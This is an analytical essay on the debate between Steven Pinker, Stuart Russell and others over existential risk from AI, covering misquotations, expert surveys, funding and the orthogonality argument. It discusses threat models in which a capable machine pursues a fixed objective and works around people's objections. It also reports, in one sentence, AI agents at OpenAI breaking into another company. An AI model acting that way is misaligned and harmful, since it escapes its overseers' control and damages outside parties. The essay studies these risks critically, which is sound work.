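The version of the argument in which an AI has many goals was harder to find than the paperclip example. Pinker answered Russell by saying that "the scare stories all involve systems that are given a single goal", and he was right about the stories. Proponents had chosen the simplest examples because they were easy to remember, and those were the ones skeptics remembered. Pinker also asked whether AI researchers needed a warning against building a machine to maximize happiness. At least one had proposed something similar. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested that machines should learn to recognize happiness in people's faces and voices, and that engineers should make this happiness the basis of a superintelligent machine's values. Yudkowsky came up with the smiley-face example in reply, so he was criticizing a real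 proposal, though a single proposal doesn't show that companies would have acted on it.

Pinker has a good defense against the charge that he attacked a straw man, because Russell did write the cancer example. But he mistakenly treated the example as the whole argument. He kept doing so for a while after Russell explained that the number of goals didn't matter, and countered that the happiness machine was the real straw man. Near the end he addressed the idea of a ranking over futures, answering that engineers should build tools for specific problems instead of a machine that pursues such a ranking by any means. That answer responds to Russell's actual argument, and Russell also wanted to replace the standard model, though with a different design.

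### Superintelligence around the corner

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker complained that hype had misled observers into thinking artificial general intelligence was "just around the corner". He had written in 2015 that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been", which left people a long time to plan.

Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close, or on anyone's ability to predict when it would come, though he thought it somewhat likely to happen this century. In *Stuart Russell on the Future of A.I.*, Russell recalled that he had put a section called "What if we do succeed?" into the first edition of his textbook in 1994, when most of the field wasn't thinking about success, probably because it seemed too far away. He told Pinker in 2020 that he was "certainly not one of those" who worried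 because they thought superintelligence was imminent. He said he would be reasonably confident only that it would arrive by the end of the century, and that most experts expected it around the middle.

Musk is again the exception. In a 2014 comment on Edge that soon disappeared from the site, he put the risk of something seriously dangerous happening within five years, or ten at most. Pinker's sentence about misled observers may describe people like Musk, but it doesn't describe Bostrom or Russell, whose argument didn't depend on an early date.

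Pinker described the argument more accurately when he wrote about speed. He mocked "foom", a nickname for an intelligence explosion so fast that people would be "powerless to stop it" from the moment they turned the machine on. He exaggerated, but Yudkowsky did defend a very rapid takeoff, and Bostrom thought that once machines reached roughly human ability, the step to superintelligence would more likely be fast than slow. Someone who believes this can also think that machines won't reach human ability for eighty years.

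Pinker also wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build an artificial general intelligence. Torres cited a survey in which Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, had counted at least 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches. The count doesn't show that any of them would succeed, but Pinker's claim was false. The error mattered because readers who believe nobody is trying to build an artificial general intelligence have little reason to ask what would happen if someone did.

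Pinker seems to have misdescribed the risk argument despite knowing some of the literature. A commenter on *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought he had read parts of Bostrom's books and knew the main examples, but had dismissed the risks for reasons the books specifically addressed. Pinker's list of scenarios supports this, since it is accurate but omits much of the reasoning behind the scenarios.

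### Russell in the list of skeptics

Pinker's reading of Russell is the clearest textual mistake in the dispute. He ends his discussion of AI disasters in *Enlightenment Now* with Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but "just call it 'building bridges.'" Pinker takes this to mean that safety is already part of engineering, so AI researchers will naturally build beneficial AI and nobody needs to warn them.

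But Russell wanted AI research to *become* like bridge-building. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the interviewer opened by asking about his view that the field should aim for AI that is "provably aligned" with human values. He would have had no reason to recommend this goal if researchers were already pursuing it. He also said that people needed to think far more about the consequences of success. Civil engineers can leave "that don't fall down" unsaid because they know how to calculate whether a bridge will stand. Russell told Pinker in 2020 that nobody had a clue how to do the equivalent for human preferences.

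Pinker quoted Russell's words and reversed their purpose. Russell was describing a standard that his field didn't meet, and Pinker presented it as reassurance.

Pinker's book also listed Russell among the AI experts who were publicly skeptical that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. When Torres asked him about this, Russell replied by email that he had seen it and that it was "an incorrect characterization". Russell's position wasn't hard to find in 2018. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015) had called for research on avoiding the pitfalls of AI as well as on maximizing its benefits. In a 2016 article for *Scientific American*, Russell rejected several of the reassurances that he later argued against in *Human Compatible*.

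In January 2019 Pinker confirmed that he had put Russell on the list, and he defended the choice. In an email that Why Evolution Is True published, he pointed out that Russell had written that "there are reasons for optimism" and had given five ways people would manage the risks. Pinker thought these were reasons to consider the fears ill-conceived in the first place.

This defense doesn't work. A doctor who is optimistic about treating a disease hasn't said that the disease is harmless, and much of Russell's optimism depended on people doing the work that Pinker considered unnecessary. But Torres also exaggerates by comparing the mistake to calling Darwin a creationist, because Russell partly agreed with Pinker. He told Pinker in 2020 that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, and the two men differed less in their forecasts than in their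 arguments. Pinker could accurately have quoted Russell as a hopeful expert, but not as a skeptical one.

### Torres's critique and Pinker's answer

Torres found the error about Russell while checking Pinker's chapter for *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, which reproduces the text a few sentences at a time and comments on each passage. Torres also looked up the sources in Pinker's notes and wrote to some of the people Pinker had quoted. Writing to them was the most useful step, because they can say what they meant. Their answers can't settle every complaint, since a writer may fairly quote someone in support of a conclusion that person rejects.

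Pinker quotes Eric Zencey as saying "there is seduction in apocalyptic thinking", because people who believe they live in the Last Days can feel that their lives have historical meaning. Pinker took the line from an article by Ronald Bailey in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which gave no source. Torres traced it to a 1988 essay by Zencey about his own earlier hope that industrial society would collapse and give way to something better. Zencey, whom Pinker calls an engineer, is a political economist. He told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", and that people kept using it to suggest he didn't fear an ecological apocalypse.

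Torres's claim that Pinker made Zencey's sentence mean the opposite of what Zencey intended is too strong, and Pinker answered it well. He had attributed to Zencey only the view that apocalyptic thinking is seductive. Zencey had told him in their correspondence that he did mean to warn about this, adding that "that doesn't make it wrong". Still, a reader of Pinker's chapter would probably think Zencey agreed with him, and Pinker could have prevented that with half a sentence.

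Pinker's answer about Kai Bird is weaker. Bird wrote in a *New York Times* book review that "these grim facts" should lead any reasonable person to conclude that "humanity is screwed". Pinker uses the line to illustrate a general fatalism about the future, which he calls the greatest danger of all. Bird was writing only about nuclear weapons. He told Torres that he hadn't meant Armageddon was inevitable, although he did think someone would more likely than not use the weapons. Pinker replied that he had woven some pithy words into an irreverent transition and had never claimed that Bird agreed with him. But he had still made Bird an example of the attitude he was attacking.

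Torres's complaint about how Pinker cites David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, who study how to feed people after a global catastrophe, is minor. Pinker credits them in a note to a sentence about growing food under lights powered by nuclear fusion, but Denkenberger told Torres that they had written only about existing technology. Pinker replied that the scenario was deliberately far-fetched and that he hadn't claimed anyone endorsed it, which seems a sufficient answer. Denkenberger also told Torres that Pinker was too dismissive of technological risks, but that objection doesn't concern the citation.

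Two findings in the longer critique are more serious, and Pinker's email doesn't address them because it answers the *Salon* article. One concerns the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived. Pinker calls the threat barely more serious than the words on a street prophet's sandwich board. His note cites a short *New York Times* article and its accompanying video. According to Torres, the article's writer concluded that the whole thing had not been a goof, because there had been legitimate concerns among the exaggerations. The video's narrator reported a Senate finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 percent. Pinker's counterargument was that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems, but he should have told his readers that his own source disagreed with him.

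The other finding concerns Pinker's claim that psychological biases, such as the ease of imagining a disaster, tend to inflate experts' estimates of extreme risks. He cites six pages of his earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, but Torres reports that those pages are about the statistics of terrorism and never mention the biases. If so, Pinker gave no evidence for a claim he relies on to set aside the estimates of people who disagree with him.

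Many of Torres's other complaints are differences of opinion. Pinker thinks that constant talk of doom makes people despair, while Torres thinks fear can spur them to act and cites Torres's own career as an example. Torres also dislikes the word "exotic" for dangers from new technology. To dispute the claim that these dangers are highly improbable, Torres cites an informal survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which the median expert gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. Torres considers it anti-intellectual to ignore such experts. But people who already find extinction plausible are likely to be the ones who choose to study it, so a skeptic can reasonably discount the figure.

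Torres also objects that Pinker sets optimists against pessimists, although many people who worry about extinction have utopian hopes for technology. The objection is partly fair, but Pinker wrote that those who warn of the newer dangers are often scientists and technologists, unlike the "romantics and Luddites" who warned of the older ones.

In his email, Pinker admitted to one error, the spelling of a research center's name, which he had corrected in a later printing. He didn't mention Zencey's profession or the 45 projects. He was right to object when Torres adopted the word "denialism", which Baum and others had modeled on climate denialism, because evidence of warming already exists and nobody could have had comparable evidence about a machine that hadn't been built. But he also criticized Torres for appealing to authority, and in the next few lines he appealed to a list and a survey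 of AI researchers himself.

In the best passage of the email, Pinker describes a "two-step" he saw in Russell and others, who imagine an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards and then announce that we must have safeguards. Even his food processor has a safety guard, he wrote. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers the paperclip machine as a prediction. It fits Russell less well, because he objected to a way of designing machines that engineers already used, and he thought that adding safeguards one at a time would always leave something out.

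On his blog, Coyne dismissed Torres's objections about AI as differences of opinion. Many of them were, but the one about Russell was not, since Russell is the best authority on whether he is a skeptic. Häggström (2019), who took Torres's side, disclosed that he and Torres had written a paper together after a research program he had helped to organize. This connection makes his support less independent.

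### How Russell described Pinker

Russell wasn't always fair to Pinker in their conversation either. He said that Pinker seemed to use "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish, which makes a dangerous superintelligence impossible by definition. Pinker had given him some grounds for this by saying that AI which avoids idiotic side effects "is just AI". But in *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker claimed only that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and work out what a speaker means. That claim is about what an intelligent machine could understand, and it doesn't rule out danger by definition, because a machine could do both things for a criminal.

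Russell also compared the idea of solving the control problem without discussing it to the attitude of the Communist Party committee at Chernobyl, which kept insisting that nothing bad was happening. Pinker had called much of the discussion a waste of effort, but he told Russell that he was "obviously" in favor of anticipating the ways a system could fail. He objected to treating human extinction as one of them.

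## Who was worried, and who paid for the work?

Pinker criticized Torres for appealing to authority, then cited a survey of AI researchers himself. Both camps counted experts whenever the count favored them. Skeptics often said that the worry came from billionaires and journalists, and that the people who built AI didn't share it. Counting experts can test that claim, though it can't show whether the worry was justified.

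### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who had put the fear of AI down to ignorance, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016, the AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honored for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by a research group that studies the future of AI, gives 80 replies, a response rate of 41 percent:

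- In the next 10 years: 0 percent
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5 percent
- In more than 25 years: 67.5 percent
- Never: 25 percent

That September, Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review*, under a subtitle saying that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He inferred the fellows' views on the threat from their answers about dates, treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". On that assumption, he could count 92.5 percent of them as unworried.

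Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked respondents about a threat. Russell had taken the poll himself and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as unworried, even though he was one of the best-known people in the field to worry about AI. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, because he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

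They also said that Bostrom had asked the question Etzioni left out. He had surveyed the hundred most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is better evidence than Etzioni's, but the 15 percent includes outcomes that are merely bad, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction. It also comes from at most a hundred people.

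Etzioni answered on 2 November. He apologized for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he welcomed the agreement that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He left the other differences to be settled over time. He didn't explain how a question about dates could measure worry, and Dafoe and Russell were right that it couldn't. The poll is still evidence against the view, in 2016, that superintelligence was ten years away, since none of the 80 fellows agreed with it.

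### Alexander's list

Journalists had made Etzioni's claim before he did. In 2015 *Popular Science* reported that "genuine A.I. researchers" weren't worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, but Russell found that the article contradicted its own four interviews. In May 2015 Scott Alexander collected counterexamples in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex, and Russell relies on that list in *Human Compatible*.

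Alexander listed only prominent professors and respected industry scientists. He named ten living researchers, as well as Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten included Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, a method in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton had warned that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries".

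Alexander's list is enough to refute the claim that no real expert was worried, but it can't show how common the worry was, because he was looking for worried experts. He also included people who had made strong statements about either extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence. Many people find that prospect attractive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist on the list, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

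In the post, Alexander also looked up what the skeptics had said. Yann LeCun, probably the most vocal of them, thought there was plenty of time, but he had also said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom headlines presented as unafraid, told NPR that even a small chance of such scenarios made it worth investing time and effort. A journalist could honestly put either man in either camp, depending on which sentence he quoted, so any simple count of the worried and the unworried is unreliable.

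Readers argued under the post about whose opinion should count. One wrote that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, so their belief is weak evidence. Alexander replied that skeptics couldn't dismiss AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because then nobody would be left to trust. Another reader answered that both complaints might be true. He was right, but a skeptic who accepts both can't then cite experts who aren't worried.

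### What researchers said when someone asked them

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, and has asked them about extinction. It isn't neutral, since its blog also carries arguments that AI could doom humanity, but it publishes its methods.

| Survey taken | Respondents | What they gave a probability for | Median answer |
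|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | A long-run effect that is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 10% |

The 2016 survey is the relevant one for the skeptical books. Slate Star Codex reported that Grace's team had approached 1,634 experts, so about 22 percent replied. It considered them a better cross-section of the field than Bostrom's earlier sample, which had included too many people from futurist conferences. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the same 5 percent median for the first two surveys. So when Pinker was writing, the typical respondent thought extinction or something comparable was unlikely but didn't rule it out.

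Respondents disagreed widely in 2023, when answers to the extinction question ranged from 0 to 100 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent for the 1,321 people who answered that question, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

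AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian business site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer to the general extinction question was 18.3 percent. When the team pooled three versions of the question, 51 percent of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. All of them answered in December 2024, before the incidents of 2026.

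The same researchers were divided over the pace of AI development. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster one, 34 percent a slower one and 29 percent the current one. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, which is close to what Russell was asking for.

Some of the results favor the milder skeptics. When AI Impacts listed possible harms over the next thirty years, 83 percent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Melanie Mitchell could fairly cite both findings, since her complaint was about priorities, and a researcher can give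 extinction a 10 percent chance while worrying mostly about other things.

Other recent studies found plenty of concern among smaller or more select groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more skeptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping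 frontier development.

### How far the surveys can carry the argument

Nine out of ten researchers AI Impacts invited in December 2024 didn't answer. If all of those would have put the risk below 10 percent, the share who put it at 10 percent or higher would fall from 51 percent of respondents to about 4 percent of everyone invited. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on why people didn't answer.

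Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face (not Melanie Mitchell, the author), told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that she had ignored her invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey because she doesn't generally answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She thought such habits might skew the results. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose participants might well have put other harms first.

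The survey team checked for this problem in 2023, and the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is somewhat reassuring, but the team could compare only traits it knew about the people who didn't reply, and it didn't know their opinions about extinction.

Self-selection can badly distort survey results. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience an adapted version of the 2023 extinction question. The average answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' average. The event took place more than two years after the researchers' survey and the wording was slightly different, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

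The forecasts also depended on wording. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the date moved to 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled view. The answers about extinction varied less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that three of the four versions of the question in 2023 produced a median of 5 percent, and the other produced 10 percent. A different team got 2 percent with slightly different wording in a 2019 survey.

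Readers also have to check what each source counts as a disaster. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT panel of 272 experts who gave 18 kinds of AI risk more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But the panel's definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The article also mentions an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated chance of extinction from AI this century was about 3 percent.

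The surveys are good evidence about what the respondents believe, and they show that Etzioni's subtitle was wrong about a large part of his field. But they are poor evidence about the size of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so nobody can tell whose guesses deserve more trust. Proponents overstate the evidence if they present a median of 5 or 10 percent as a scientific finding about the chance of extinction.

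### The billionaires

Rich donors did help pay for the work. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which passed it on to researchers. That August, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, so Musk's gift could have funded both for about five years.

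Larger grants followed from Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It granted about $5.5 million to launch Russell's center at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI had launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and others, though it received only a fraction of that. Its founders wanted to build advanced AI as well as make it safe, so counting the whole sum as funding for work on AI risk would be misleading.

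Critics are therefore right that billionaires paid for much of this work. A few donors largely decided which institutes could grow and which questions young researchers could make a living studying. Russell also sat on the advisory board of the institute that Musk had funded. Researchers whose salaries depend on a problem have a reason not to say it is imaginary, and Pinker was entitled to raise this.

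But the donors weren't the first to worry. Turing, Wiener and Russell himself had raised the concern long before Musk gave any money. DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board to look into such risks when Google bought the company in 2014. The press did a great deal to hide this history. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2015) complained that the media focused relentlessly on Musk, Hawking and Gates, and she pointed readers to Alexander's list instead.

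The skeptics can also be suspected of financial motives, since people who build AI for a living have at least as much reason to call it safe as Russell had to call it dangerous. LeCun ran AI research for Facebook, and Google paid about $500 million for DeepMind, fifty times Musk's gift.

Knowing who paid is most useful when readers have to take someone's word, as with the results of an experiment they can't repeat. It matters much less for an argument whose premises are all stated. Russell claims that a machine optimizing a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. If that is false, someone can show where the reasoning fails, regardless of Moskovitz's funding.

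### Warnings as advertising

In 2013, LeCun complained about hype, by which he meant inflated promises. He wrote that it had "killed AI four times in the last five decades" because disappointed funders cut their budgets. More recently, critics have charged that warnings about AI risk are themselves a sales pitch, because a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

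This suspicion makes little sense for 2014 or 2019, when Bostrom and Russell had no chatbot to sell. It became more reasonable in 2023. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed a statement that year that compared the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies continued to build more capable systems after that.

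The charge came up again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that senior people sounded more frightened in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

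Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that this favorite statistic of the AI industry isn't based on data. She is right that nobody calculated it from observed frequencies, and a round number can make a guess sound like a measurement. But she also restated Hubinger's claim as a prediction about 2030, several years earlier than he said. The summary of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has a similar error, though the article itself gives the correct period.

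Hubinger's figure also differs from the AI Impacts median in what it measures. His was for extinction within ten years, while the surveyed researchers gave a probability with no deadline and could include a permanent loss of human control that left people alive. The survey figure did not come mainly from the industry, because researchers at the leading companies now publish less and were probably underrepresented in the sample.

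Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and now leads AI science at the AI Now Institute, made a deeper objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If humanity survives the next ten years, Hubinger can say that he gave survival nearly 90 percent. This is a weakness of his forecast and a good reason to look instead at the claims about machine behavior that the forecast rests on, some of which researchers can test.

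If warnings about AI risk were marketing, they ought to stop when they start to cost money. Coxon gave up his job. Employees who call for a slower pace, as in the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", are asking for something that could cost their employers business. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents had broken into another company. These actions don't look like marketing, although OpenAI may also have paused to repair its reputation after an embarrassing incident.

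It is easier to believe that the employees are sincere than that they are impartial. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

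Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. He wasn't satisfied when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace and Altman agreed. He said the companies exaggerate how much they need to wait for one another, since any of them could simply stop.

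## Would an intelligent machine misread its goals?

Russell states the premises of his argument about fixed objectives, so readers can judge it without first deciding whose experts to trust. Pinker mainly objects that the disaster scenarios refute themselves, because a machine clever enough to remake the world would also be clever enough to work out what people meant. Rodney Brooks and Melanie Mitchell made related objections, but a good answer to one of these three skeptics may not answer the other two.

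### Pinker's two absurdities

In Popular Science, Pinker writes that the scenarios depend on two absurd premises. The first is that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI would be "so moronic" that they gave it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains would cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". He says that only a robot in a television comedy would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting the light.

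This rests on his view that balancing goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so engineers couldn't forget to install these abilities. In a passage reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a machine that cared only about paperclips "artificially stupid" and adds that no sophisticated society would "invent and empower" one.

The scenarios depend on two premises, one about the machine and one about its designers, so Pinker's objection succeeds if either is false. Proponents have a very good answer about the machine but a weaker one about the designers.

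In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) complained of hysteria about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. Russell quotes his argument that no program could be clever enough to "subvert human society" in pursuit of its assigned goals and yet fail to understand the problems it was causing people.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Russell answers that the machine may be well aware of the problems its plan would cause for people, but that they are "none of its concern". If the best plan for reaching its goals harms people, the goals left out something people value, and the machine's objective gives it no reason to avoid the harm.

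Brooks's literal claim may be right, since a program could hardly outmaneuver a whole society without knowing a great deal about what people want and how they react. But it could use that knowledge to get around people's objections, as swindlers do, just as easily as to respect them.

Russell calls Brooks's remark the most explicit critique of the orthogonality thesis, but that seems wrong. Brooks denies that a very clever machine could be oblivious, and someone can agree with him and still think that such a machine could have almost any final goal. Pinker holds roughly this combination of views. In the conversation the Future of Life Institute published in 2020, he said that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions", a point he credited to David Hume.

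Pinker accepts that goals and intelligence are separate, yet he expects intelligence to keep the machine's behavior sensible. Whether it would depends on how the machine gets its goal. Under the standard model, the machine only has to find the actions that score best. It never has to work out what its objective was supposed to express, just as a chess program doesn't have to work out why anyone invented chess. If engineers instead build a machine whose objective is to do what its users mean, extra intelligence makes it safer, because understanding people better makes it better at its job.

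Pinker's example of killing the light is about a machine that follows spoken orders, whereas Russell worries about a machine that maximizes a score. Pinker is right that a clever listener wouldn't misunderstand the order. But a machine that tries to do what people mean already has a good objective. Pinker assumes that designers have already given it that objective, which is the part that proponents consider difficult.

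Proponents are partly responsible for this misunderstanding, because they liked to tell stories about genies and King Midas, in which someone makes a wish and gets a stupidly literal result. Even Russell's wording can mislead. Mitchell quotes him asking what would happen if a climate machine "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero", which makes it sound as if the machine has made a mistake. But if its whole objective is to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, killing everyone might achieve that, so the machine would not have misunderstood its goal.

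This reply is older than *Enlightenment Now*. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that a machine might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue only the goal they coded. A year earlier, the writer Rob Bensinger had published a post called "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". Pinker repeated several of the proponents' examples in 2018 but did not answer this point.

In 2020 he suggested one way to get from reasoning to morality. People who need to persuade others can't insist that only their own interests count, since there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This may explain some moral progress among humans, who depend on one another. But it offers much less protection against the kind of machine the gorilla problem is about, one that doesn't need anyone's agreement.

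Calling the machine stupid doesn't help much either. A chess program takes nothing but chess into account, and it still beats every human player. If Pinker reserves the word "intelligent" for machines that weigh everything people care about, engineers still need to know how to build one, rather than a machine that is only very good at getting a high score.

### Mitchell's doubt about separate goals

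Mitchell (2019) questioned whether general intelligence can be separated from humanlike goals and feelings, a separation Pinker accepts. She was replying to Russell in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a *New York Times* essay partly adapted from her book.

She thinks Russell and Bostrom imagine an odd machine, with the flexibility of a human mind and the speed and precision of a computer but no common sense. She argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system that includes emotions, desires and a sense of self. In her view, if anyone ever builds a machine with general intelligence, they won't be able to insert its objectives, which will develop along with its other abilities as it lives among people. It will pursue them with "the common sense, values and social judgment without which general intelligence cannot exist".

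She also doubts that such a machine would escape human limitations, and borrows an argument from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 1979 he asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons constantly do complex calculations, but we can't use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might likewise be unable to use its fast circuits directly.

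Hofstadter turned out to be partly right. Early chatbots often got long multiplications wrong even though they ran on chips that did billions of multiplications a second. But developers got around this by connecting the chatbots to calculators, so an AI's weakness at arithmetic can be temporary.

Mitchell's main argument, if correct, would rule out the literal-minded climate machine, but it wouldn't make general intelligence safe. Every tyrant has had emotions, a sense of self and an upbringing in human society, and most had enough social judgment to gain power over other people. A machine with desires and a strong sense of its own autonomy seems closer to the hostile machines in films than anything in Bostrom's book does.

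Mitchell's claim that nobody can insert a machine's objectives is also less comforting than she suggests, because it would mean that nobody can choose them either. Parents influence their children's values without being able to set them, and society copes because no child grows up to be vastly more capable than everyone else. If she is right about how goals develop, Russell has reason to worry less about the King Midas problem and more about the gorilla problem.

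She wrote "I can't prove it" about her view that general intelligence needs these human traits, and she concluded that speculation about aligning superintelligence couldn't serve as a basis for policy. That is a reasonable warning against writing detailed rules for machines that nobody understands. But if nobody understands general intelligence, nobody can be confident that good values come with it, so her argument does more to weaken Russell's confidence than to show that people shouldn't be scared.

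### What happens to an omitted good

Russell answered Pinker's example of the car, with its brakes and catalytic converter, by arguing that many goals still amount to a single ranking of possible futures. Any machine with several goals needs a way to decide between them, such as a rule for how much speed to give up for a little more safety. Once its designers have settled all such trade-offs, the machine can compare any two futures and will behave as though it had one complicated goal.

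The catalytic converter is a surprisingly good example for Russell. American carmakers made it standard only in the mid-1970s, after more than sixty years of mass-producing cars with little regard for exhaust emissions. Pinker can answer that people noticed the smog and fixed the problem. Both points matter because the harm from an omitted goal depends partly on how much happens before somebody notices.

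Suppose a machine divides 90 units of some resource among three goods, A, B and C. A person's welfare is the product of the three amounts, so she needs some of each. The engineers forgot about C and told the machine to maximize A times B. It starts from a division that gives C the most and shifts units step by step.

| A | B | C | The machine's score (A × B) | The person's welfare (A × B × C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
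| 20 | 20 | 50 | 400 | 20,000 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 45 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 | 0 |

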